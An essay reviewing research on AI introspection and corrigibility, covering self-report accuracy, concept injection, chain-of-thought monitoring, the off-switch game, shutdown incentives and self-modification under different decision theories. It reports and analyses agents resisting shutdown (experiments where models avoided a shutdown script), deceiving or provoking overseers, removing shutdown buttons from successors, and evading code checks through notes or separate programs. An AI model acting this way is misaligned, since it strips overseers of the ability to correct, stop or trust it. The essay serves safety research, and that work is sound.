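Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people are often wrong about why they did something. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often preferred the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons much as an onlooker would, from common ideas about what causes such choices.

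Later studies measured how accurately people describe their own decision procedures. Suppose someone says that quiet matters twice as much to them as daylight when they choose a flat. Researchers can have them choose between many pairs of flats, calculate the weights that best reproduce those choices, and compare them with the stated weights. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that such studies disagree about how accurate people are. The highest correlation found is about 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Even in that study, the stated weights accounted for only about 64% of the variation in the inferred ones, though some of the mismatch may come from errors in the inference.

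### Describing preferences learned in training

The same method works on language models, with the advantage that researchers can choose the models' preferences. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks, without describing it. The models could then describe it to some extent. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cites a model that was trained to write insecure code and then stated, "The code I write is insecure." But *Introspection Adapters* (2026), a paper on training models to report what they have learned, calls this ability unreliable in models without such training.

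Plunkett and colleagues tested more detailed preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five features. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then asked each model how heavily each feature counted, in a separate conversation so that the model could not look back at its choices.

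The reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. After the models were trained on correct reports for half the decision-makers, the correlation for the other half was about 0.75. Their reports also became more accurate for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o.

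These reports are nearly as accurate as the best human ones, but they are better evidence of what a model will choose than of why. The inferred weights summarise a pattern of choices, and a network could produce that pattern without computing a weighted sum. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected, since training them to choose a certain way may also have trained them to describe themselves that way.

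### Whether a model knows itself better than others know it

An agent's account is most useful if it contains something an outsider could not have guessed. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to answer questions about its own responses, such as whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first, then asked both about the first model's responses on new tasks.

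Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* raises the objection that two models with different training may be bad at imitating each other, which would give each an advantage in predicting itself even without introspection.

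The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would abandon an answer if a user challenged it, a question that matters more to an overseer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models could not predict features of their longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may briefly simulate its answer and read the property from that, which would work only for short answers. They concede that the skill has no practical use so far, because anyone who wants a model's answer can run the prompt.

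An overseer wants to know how an agent tends to behave across many situations, including those that are impractical to stage. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models about their tendencies on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking company policy. They measured how each model's behaviour varied between situations and compared this with several predictions.

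| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself and given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves and shown the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

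On some of these evaluations, almost all the reliable variation was specific to the model, so there was something for the models to know about themselves. Yet asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Like the shoppers, the models seem to have described themselves using common ideas about how such agents behave. On evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models given only a description also rated themselves more favourably than a generic agent, putting their own rate about 15 percentage points lower. The largest models did not do detectably better, but the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a small improvement.

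Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training and got the same gains, but those gains helped little with broader questions. Llama-3.3-70B went from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting single answers, but its reports of its general tendencies barely changed, from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19.

Some recent evidence is positive. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which frontier models show knowledge of their own policies that other models lack. It also finds that this ability does not transfer easily between tasks, so an overseer could not assume it extends to an agent's account of how it decides.

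### Reporting a cause that researchers put there

Researchers need to know the real cause in advance to check whether a report names it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created known causes by changing a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. For each of 50 words, he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding the difference to the model's activations in a later conversation pushed it towards that word's concept. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought this way and asked whether it noticed one.

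A report counted as correct only if the model said it noticed something and named the injected concept. It had to notice before writing the word, so that it could not infer the answer from its own output. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injections also did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

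In Lindsey's setting, a positive report from this model was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial was only weak evidence that there had been none. If half of all trials involve an injection and the model misses 80% of them, a denial lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Lindsey also warns that the model may have invented the other details in its successful reports, such as what the injected thought felt like.

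Follow-up studies raise doubts about what the model is noticing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often reported these trials as injections too. Even when the models could choose "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, they could not tell the two cases apart. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but not identify what, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

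Neither study could test Claude's internals, so Lindsey's result may still hold for the models he used. An agent that could report only that something was unusual might still help an overseer detect tampering. It would help much less in explaining a choice, because the overseer needs to know which consideration decided it.

### Reasoning that the agent writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the overseer gets an account without asking for one. Plunkett and colleagues point out that this text sometimes omits factors that guided the answer. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good is a risky remedy, since it could teach the model to leave out whatever the overseer dislikes. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. An overseer who relied on such text to approve one version of an agent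 therefore cannot assume that it will be as informative for the next.

### Accounts that go out of date

A model's predictions about itself can partly keep up with changes in its behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The further training changed how it behaved but included no questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they were still wrong in nearly two cases out of three.

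Training an agent to describe itself can also make the description out of date, because the training changes the agent. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to predict that behaviour, but it also shifted, about five times as much in Llama-3.3-70B as in Gemma-4-31B. Gemma's new description fitted its new behaviour well, while Llama's partly described its old behaviour. More rounds of training might make the description and the behaviour match, but an agent that keeps rewriting itself may never stay the same for long enough, since each account covers only the version that gave it.

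### A possible threshold for introspection

A program can in principle contain a complete description of itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, preprint, July 2026) builds on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. The theorem guarantees that, for any computable way of turning one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If the transformation turns a program into one that simulates it for *T* steps, then some program simulates itself for *T* steps. Zhang and colleagues call this ability introspection.

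Such programs have been proved to exist. Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that a program that can direct any change to itself must contain a description of itself. They conjecture that an AI system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it starts with this kind of introspection, and that systems that lack it will stall or get worse. They judge that current language models lack it, but say this judgment rests on an assessment of the models' architecture and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

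Even if the conjecture is true, crossing the threshold would not solve the overseer's problem. A program that can print its own source code gives a perfectly accurate account of itself, but the overseer may be unable to predict from the code what the program will do. A useful account has to be far shorter than the procedure, so it must omit details, and the overseer has to find out whether any of those details matter.

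### Testing a stated decision theory

If an agent says "I follow EDT", we can derive definite predictions from that short account. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that could help test it. Some questions measure skill and have an agreed answer, such as what EDT recommends in a particular case. Others ask for the model's own view where decision theorists disagree. The tested models varied widely in their views, and the more skilled ones tended to favour EDT. Each model's views were fairly consistent across types of question.

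An overseer could test whether an agent's choices match its stated theory as follows:

1. Check the agent's skill with questions that have agreed answers. Otherwise, an agent that claims to follow EDT and takes both boxes may only have miscalculated.
2. Ask which theory it follows.
3. In separate conversations, have it make choices on which the theories differ, mixed with choices on which they agree.
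4. Have another model predict the same choices without seeing the agent's account. If it does equally well, the account has told the overseer nothing new.

The prizes should differ from those in the famous version, because the agent may have memorised the usual answers. Suppose the open box holds $1,000 and the closed box holds either $2,000 or nothing. An EDT agent should take only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. At 80%, taking only the closed box is worth $1,600 on average and taking both is worth $1,400. At 70%, taking only the closed box is worth $1,400 and taking both is worth $1,600.

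| Situation | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor is right 80% of the time | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| The predictor is right 70% of the time | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| It is right 80% of the time, and the agent can see the $2,000 in the closed box | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| It is right 80% of the time, and the agent fixes its choice before the forecast | One box | One box | One box |

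The second row can identify an agent that has merely learned to say "one box", and the fourth can identify one that always takes both boxes. The third distinguishes EDT from UDT, but only if the predictor forecast what the agent would do after seeing the money.

The overseer could even stage the problem with real payments, by running a copy of the agent to get a forecast and then reversing the forecast at random one time in five, so that it is right 80% of the time. But Neal argues that a chooser may not know whether it is the original or the copy. Suppose a CDT agent thinks it is equally likely to be either, and wants the original to be paid. If it is the copy, taking one box raises the chance that the closed box is full from 20% to 80%, which is worth $1,200. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, as an EDT agent would, and the overseer can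 no longer tell the two apart. Basing the forecast on the agent's earlier choices would avoid this.

If a skilled agent chooses against its stated theory in repeated trials, its account is false, whatever the reason. Passing the test shows only that the account fits the choices made in it. A program that looked up the right answers in a table would also pass, as would an agent that recognised the test and kept its answers consistent until it ended. The overseer can make both less likely by hiding problems with the same structure in ordinary work, such as a negotiation with a client who has read the agent's code. But if the agent can tell staged negotiations from real ones, its choices in the staged ones may not show what it will do in the real ones.

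## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its overseer

An overseer can test an agent, read its code and question it about its choices, but these checks depend on the agent leaving them in place. An agent that can rewrite itself could delete the code that submits its changes for approval, or build a successor that lacks it. Whether it would want to depends partly on how it judges changes to itself.

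### Why an ideal agent keeps its goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al.) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. The agent finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its goal with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens.

- An agent that judges the future by whatever goal it will have by then types the command, because no other future scores higher. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its full marks.
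- An agent that doesn't realise a rewrite will affect its later choices has no reason to make the change or to avoid it, so it may damage itself by accident.
- An agent that foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present goal leaves the goal alone, because its future self would stop trying to win.

If an agent foresees the effects of its changes, judges them by its present goal and always chooses optimally, its successors will provably serve that goal as well as it would have done itself. Adopting a successor that would choose worse after some observation would lower the agent's expected score now, so the agent would reject it. It may still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that makes the same choices.

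The proof covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor might play terribly after a move the agent would never make. The proof also doesn't cover the information the agent receives. The chess agent could keep its goal and still tamper with the program that reports who won, and an agent whose goal is a high score from its overseer could tamper with the scoring.

### How small errors can grow

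Real agents don't choose optimally. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that even slightly worse choices can undo the guarantee. In their model, an agent can earn up to 1 point at each step, and it multiplies the value of a point by a discount factor γ for each step it has to wait. Its choices are good but imperfect, so its expected total is at most ε below the best possible. After it has had the chance to rewrite itself, its expected loss from step *t* onwards can be as large as

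min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The second quantity, 1/(1−γ), is everything the agent could earn from that step on.

Discounting causes the growth. When the agent chooses its first successor, a loss of δ points at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t*−1)δ, and the agent may overlook anything that counts for less than ε. With γ = 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10 points. Losing all 10 from step 67 onwards counts as less than 0.01 at the start, so with ε = 0.01 the agent could adopt a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and is useless from then on. With γ = 0.99, the successor would have to work for more than 900 steps first. An agent that had the same margin of error but could not modify itself would lose at most 0.01 from any point onwards.

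Errors in what the agent knows don't grow in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, belief or discount factor picks successors that share its mistake. For example, if it misjudges the value of each step by at most 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 of its 10 points, however long it has been running.

These are worst cases, and an actual agent may do much better. The model also includes no one who could correct the agent. By the same formula, if an overseer confirmed every ten steps that the agent was still within 0.01 of the best possible total, the agent's expected loss could not exceed about 0.026 points. So an agent that makes small mistakes in choosing its successors has much to gain from an overseer, if the overseer can judge it that accurately and the agent keeps the checks in place.

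### Keeping a mistaken goal

An agent that preserves its goal also preserves any mistake in it. Suppose designers reward an agent for closing customer complaints, and it closes them without solving anything. When they try to correct the goal, the agent can see that it would close fewer complaints afterwards, so it has a reason to resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that this holds even if the agent understands that its programmers meant something else. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent designed to learn better goals over time has a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

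Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time its behaviour changes. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, a comment in an online discussion of the paper, grants that keeping a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it, and that the argument shows only that dropping the goal is not irrational. This offers an overseer little reassurance, because an agent built like the one in Everitt's model scores the choice of a successor by its present goal, as it does any other action, and so keeps the goal whether or not rationality demands it.

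### The off-switch game

An agent might welcome correction if it were unsure what its goal should be. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is good for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which lets the human switch it off.

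If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, since the human will stop the action only if it is harmful, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful. But if the robot is certain of the action's value, it gains nothing by waiting and loses something if the human might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

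*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two probabilities, that the action is good and that the human is rational. In a numerical version, the action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, switching off is worth 0, and the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*.

- Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.
- If the agent defers, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is therefore worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*.

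An agent that would otherwise act therefore defers only if *e* is below 1 − *p*.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the overseer errs 20% of the time | Highest error rate the agent tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 70% | 4 | 5 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 7 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 7.9 | 1% |

An agent can therefore stop deferring to its overseer without any change in its goals. If each rewrite makes it surer of its judgement while the overseer stays the same, it will eventually expect to achieve those goals better by acting alone than by deferring.

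If the agent really is right 90% of the time, this is no loss, because the overseer is right only 80% of the time. But a bounded overseer may be unable to tell justified confidence from overconfidence. If the agent is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time, it still acts, even though acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 4.

A larger possible loss makes deference more attractive. Suppose that a bad action would lose 1,000 instead of 10, and that the agent is 99.9% confident the action is good. The agent would still act if it had no overseer, but it would defer to an overseer with an error rate of up to about 9%. If the possible loss were 10, that limit would be 0.1%.

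Overseers may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human whose chance of allowing an action rises smoothly with its value *U*, so that most mistakes concern actions that hardly matter. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

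Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission responds to the action's value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost if the human overruled the robot at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes.

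Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as unsure as possible, because it then couldn't pick useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision about the switch. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what information the agent can get, as well as on how accurate its confidence is. The model's assumption is therefore a serious limitation when an agent can read what people have written about their values.

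### When the agent misunderstands what people want

Uncertainty helps only if the agent considers the truth possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is equally likely to gain the human 2 points or lose 50, and only the human knows which. A safe action gains 1 point. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, which would make the agent think the risky action gains either 2 points or 54.

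An agent with this error is unsure of the action's value, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends. But it believes that in both cases the risky action is better than the safe one or shutting down, so nothing the human says can change its choice, and it has to interpret an order to shut down as a mistake. The error coincides with the harmful case 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 points, the human would do better never to switch the agent on.

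The result improves if designers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order. The human can then tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys, which gains 1 point in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. However, if the faulty agent can avoid receiving the order, it will, and the average is negative again.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with correction, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds new agents.

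In a simple case, an agent earns points for its task unless somebody presses a shutdown button. If the button is pressed, it earns *c* points for shutting down instead. Suppose the task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. By giving up 1 point of its task score, the agent can deceive them and lower that chance to 10%, or provoke them and raise it to 90%.

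- If it does neither, it expects 5 + 0.5*c*.
- If it deceives them, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, which is better if *c* is below 7.75.
- If it provokes them, it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*, which is better if *c* is above 10.25.

The safe range shrinks as manipulation gets easier, until only *c* = 10 is left. At that value the agent expects as much from shutting down as from carrying on, so it has no reason to spend effort on bringing about either outcome. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making agents indifferent in this way. He imagined a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. Unlike an ordinary AI, an indifferent one would have no reason to take control of the detonator or the person.

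Adding a penalty for deception is less promising. Soares and colleagues argue that the agent would still want to mislead its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They think it unwise to let the agent run such a search, even if people expect the search to fail.

### Successors without a button

According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the researchers wanted an agent that would keep its shutdown button even if it could modify itself. Indifference doesn't give the agent a reason to do this. If the agent expects 10 points whether or not anyone can shut down its successor, it gains nothing by building the button into that successor. If it could use the memory the button takes up for something worth another 0.01 points, it would leave the button out.

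Carey shows this with two nearly identical games. In one, a faulty agent lets the human shut it down because avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off. In the other, avoiding the button would leave the agent slightly better off, so it avoids the button and the human again loses on average.

Designers could instead keep adjusting the reward so that the agent always gets exactly as much for shutting down as for avoiding shutdown. The agent would then be indifferent between the two, so its choice would be undefined. Designers could add a rule that the agent defers to the human whenever it is indifferent, but it would be indifferent whenever it could affect its chance of being shut down. It would have to defer every time, leaving little point in letting it make decisions.

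### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Elliott Thornley (2024) proved that, under some common assumptions about rational preferences, an agent will reliably try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what would happen without one. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it can prefer one course of events to another of the same length but has no preference between courses of different lengths.

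An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two identical coins will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music won't choose law just because it pays a penny more. Similarly, an agent with no preference about how long it runs could ignore the small gains that lead an indifferent agent to remove its shutdown button.

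*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins on a small grid. In the version of the game he uses as an example, play ends after two steps unless the agent reaches a button that extends it to five. The trained agents choose between the two lengths at random and collect as many coins as they can in the time they have. Thorstad objects that an agent would still pass up the longer game half the time even if it offered a thousand times as many coins, so the loss of performance has no limit.

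*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also objects to the loss of performance, and adds that such an agent treats a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were certain. The agent could therefore plan for surviving a shutdown even if the chance of surviving were one in a million. The paper's method changes an agent's goal so that it accepts shutdown without seeking it, and an extension covers any new agents the agent creates.

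*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims exact corrigibility for a single round of the off-switch game, and a bounded chance of failure for agents that create copies of themselves. The bound requires each part of the agent's values to be nearly accurate and its planning to be nearly optimal, and an overseer would need some way to confirm both. The result also discounts future losses, so a loss that looks small today may be large when it occurs.

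In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving an agent the final goal of being shut down. If it found a way to escape control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. Soares and colleagues had pointed out that such an agent, without access to its own shutdown button, might do something harmful to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it appears.

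### Whether agents would resist in practice

Thorstad doubts that existing arguments show agents would resist a shutdown that could prevent a catastrophe. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad argues that a request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that cares at all about what people want may prefer to comply. He compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. This reply works only if the agent understands human preferences and gives them some weight, so it doesn't answer Carey's case, in which the agent misunderstands the request.

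The experimental evidence is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. After the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. All of these models date from 2025, and the task did not let them choose a successor.

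Christiano is more hopeful about successors because he thinks a roughly corrigible agent may tend to correct flaws in its own corrigibility and so become more corrigible. Training that rewards deference might produce such an agent. *The Veto Variable* notes that training could also produce agents that resist changes to their goals, and that no result yet shows which is more likely.

### Forbidding self-modification

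An overseer could avoid much of this uncertainty by forbidding changes to the agent's decision procedure. The overseer's tests and proofs would then still apply to the agent in use, and an agent with small errors could not replace itself with a much worse successor.

Banning the agent from rewriting itself would also prevent useful changes, such as switching to a faster program. In the two-box example, the ban would cost an average of $799,000. The agent also couldn't fix mistakes in its original design, so its overseers should still be free to change it.

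Designers might try to enforce the ban by adding a penalty for every self-modification to the agent's goal. Everitt and colleagues note that it may be hard to write a penalty that spares the useful changes. The agent would also have a reason to look for changes the penalty doesn't cover, just as it would with a penalty for deception.

Enforcing the ban from outside is easier to check. The overseer can keep the agent's code where the agent can't write to it, and compare it with a saved copy before each run. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because it examines only the program's text. But an agent's behavior can change while its code stays the same. In Everitt's model, an ordinary learning algorithm counts as one unchanging policy, even though what it has learned alters its choices. A fixed program that follows whatever instructions it finds in its own notes could adopt a new decision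 procedure by editing those notes. To prevent this, the overseer would have to restrict what the agent can remember, and so what it can learn.

An agent may also change itself indirectly, by exploiting a bug, influencing its operators or affecting how people develop the next AI system. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* cites Demski and Garrabrant's point that there is no clear boundary between an agent and its surroundings, so it may be impossible to define exactly what counts as self-modification. For example, an agent can write a separate program and hand over its work without changing its own code. Checking that the agent's file is the same as yesterday therefore doesn't show the overseer that the same procedure is making the decisions.

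Carey recommends making safety depend on one small module that people can verify, rather than on the agent's whole set of beliefs and goals being free of errors. Such a module could cut the power when the overseer orders it and refuse to run any program the overseer hasn't approved, including a successor to the agent. It would not stop the agent from wanting to get around it, and it would not help if the agent started a successor on a computer the module doesn't control.

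## Whether decision theory can say which self-modifications to approve

A ban on self-modification would also block useful changes, so an overseer needs a way to tell which changes to approve. Decision theory applies here because choosing a decision procedure is itself a choice. But agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory favour a change at one time and reject the same change at another. Updateless decision theory, which is unfinished, is meant to avoid this inconsistency.

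### Why the date of the forecast matters

On Monday, the CDT agent asks to become a one-boxer because the predictor will read its new code on Tuesday. If the overseer doesn't answer until Wednesday, the agent withdraws the request. Its goal is the same, but the change can no longer affect whether the closed box is full, so it can only lose the agent $1,000.

Soares and Fallenstein work out what a CDT agent would turn itself into if it could modify itself freely. On Monday, the agent foresees that its later self will judge actions only by their effects from then on, and it wants to prevent that. So it replaces itself with a successor that always does what would have had the best effects as judged from Monday. In Newcomb's problem, this successor takes one box if the forecast depends on code written on Monday or later, and both boxes if it depends on a copy made before then.

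For example, a second predictor may have copied the agent's code on Sunday. It forecasts Wednesday's choice by working out what that code will do, including any change the code makes to itself on Monday. The agent reasons that nothing it does on Monday can affect the copy, so promising to leave this predictor's $1,000 behind would only lose it money. It therefore leaves this case out of its request. The predictor, which is right 90% of the time, probably foresees that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent can expect far less than a one-boxer could.

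The agent would therefore ask for a change that covers only forecasts made after a certain date. If the overseer offered to extend the change to older forecasts, the agent would pay any amount under $1,000 to prevent that.

In a higher-stakes case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher who has the agent's original code can release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay, and so would not release it against an agent that was sure to refuse. Once the researcher has the code, a CDT agent would not turn itself into one that refuses, even if it still could. Under some ways of modelling the researcher's copy of the code, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

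One objection to letting a capable agent sort out its own decision theory is that the agent would improve itself only by the standard it already has.

### EDT does not recommend itself either

Soares and Fallenstein say in one sentence that EDT is unstable for similar reasons. They don't demonstrate this, but another of their blackmail cases includes the numbers needed to do so.

An agent owns shares in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks the agent for $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains this rule in the request.

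An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying is evidence that there is no scandal, but it does not prevent one.

The same agent can compare the two policies before any message arrives. An agent that pays will get the message 99.6% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. If it refuses, its expected loss is only 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. An EDT agent that anticipates the researcher's scheme will therefore ask to become one that refuses, but it won't ask if it has already read the message.

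A CDT agent refuses to pay in this case without any change to its code. So an overseer can't decide which self-modifications to approve by favoring requests from one kind of agent. With either kind, the overseer has to find out what the agent has already observed and which predictions other people have made.

### What UDT does instead

A UDT agent would not make Monday's request, because it already leaves the $1,000 behind. It does so whichever day the predictor copied its code, because it treats its choice as the output of a program that the copy also runs.

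Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. CDT and EDT agents that see heads refuse, since paying gains them nothing. A UDT agent pays because it evaluates the policy as of before the toss, when paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An overseer who saw only the payment would think the agent had given away $10 for no reason.

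Wei Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses a response to one observation at a time. When it observes *o*, it takes the action *a* with the highest value of

E[*u* | π(*o*) = *a*],

where *u* is the agent's utility, π is its policy, and the expectation uses the prior with no update on *o*.

This version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, learns that this is its second turn and presses again. Green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks its other self will press green with probability *q*, it expects to earn 10*q* dollars from green and 5(1 − *q*) from red. It presses red whenever *q* is below one third, and it may do so on both turns, earning $5 instead of $10.

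Dai's fix, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once and so presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent that expected such problems would want to become a UDT 1.1 agent, so even UDT has a version that doesn't endorse itself.

### A theorem about agents that leave themselves alone

UDT's appeal depends on its not needing to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof that UDT tiles, so they set out to provide one.

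In this model, the agent makes an observation and then picks an action. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they fix in advance what the agent will do after some other observation. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing in the agent. For a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart is going through the same motions without rewiring anything.

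The theorem that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself needs only a fairness assumption, that the agent's expected utility depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it came to behave that way. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and by fairness the two have the same expected utility. The proof is short because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to trust a later self. As a model of a real agent, this violates Vinge's principle, which says that an agent must usually approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

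The more interesting theorem is about UDT 1.0, which leaves each response until it is needed. It makes five assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be a further self-modification.
- Making a change is worth the same as performing its harmless twin, given that the agent would later respond in the fixed way anyway. This is another fairness assumption.
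- The agent knows that its later response will be the one UDT 1.0 recommends, though it need not know which response that is.
- The later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination of a present action and a later response. This excludes problems like the one with the two buttons.
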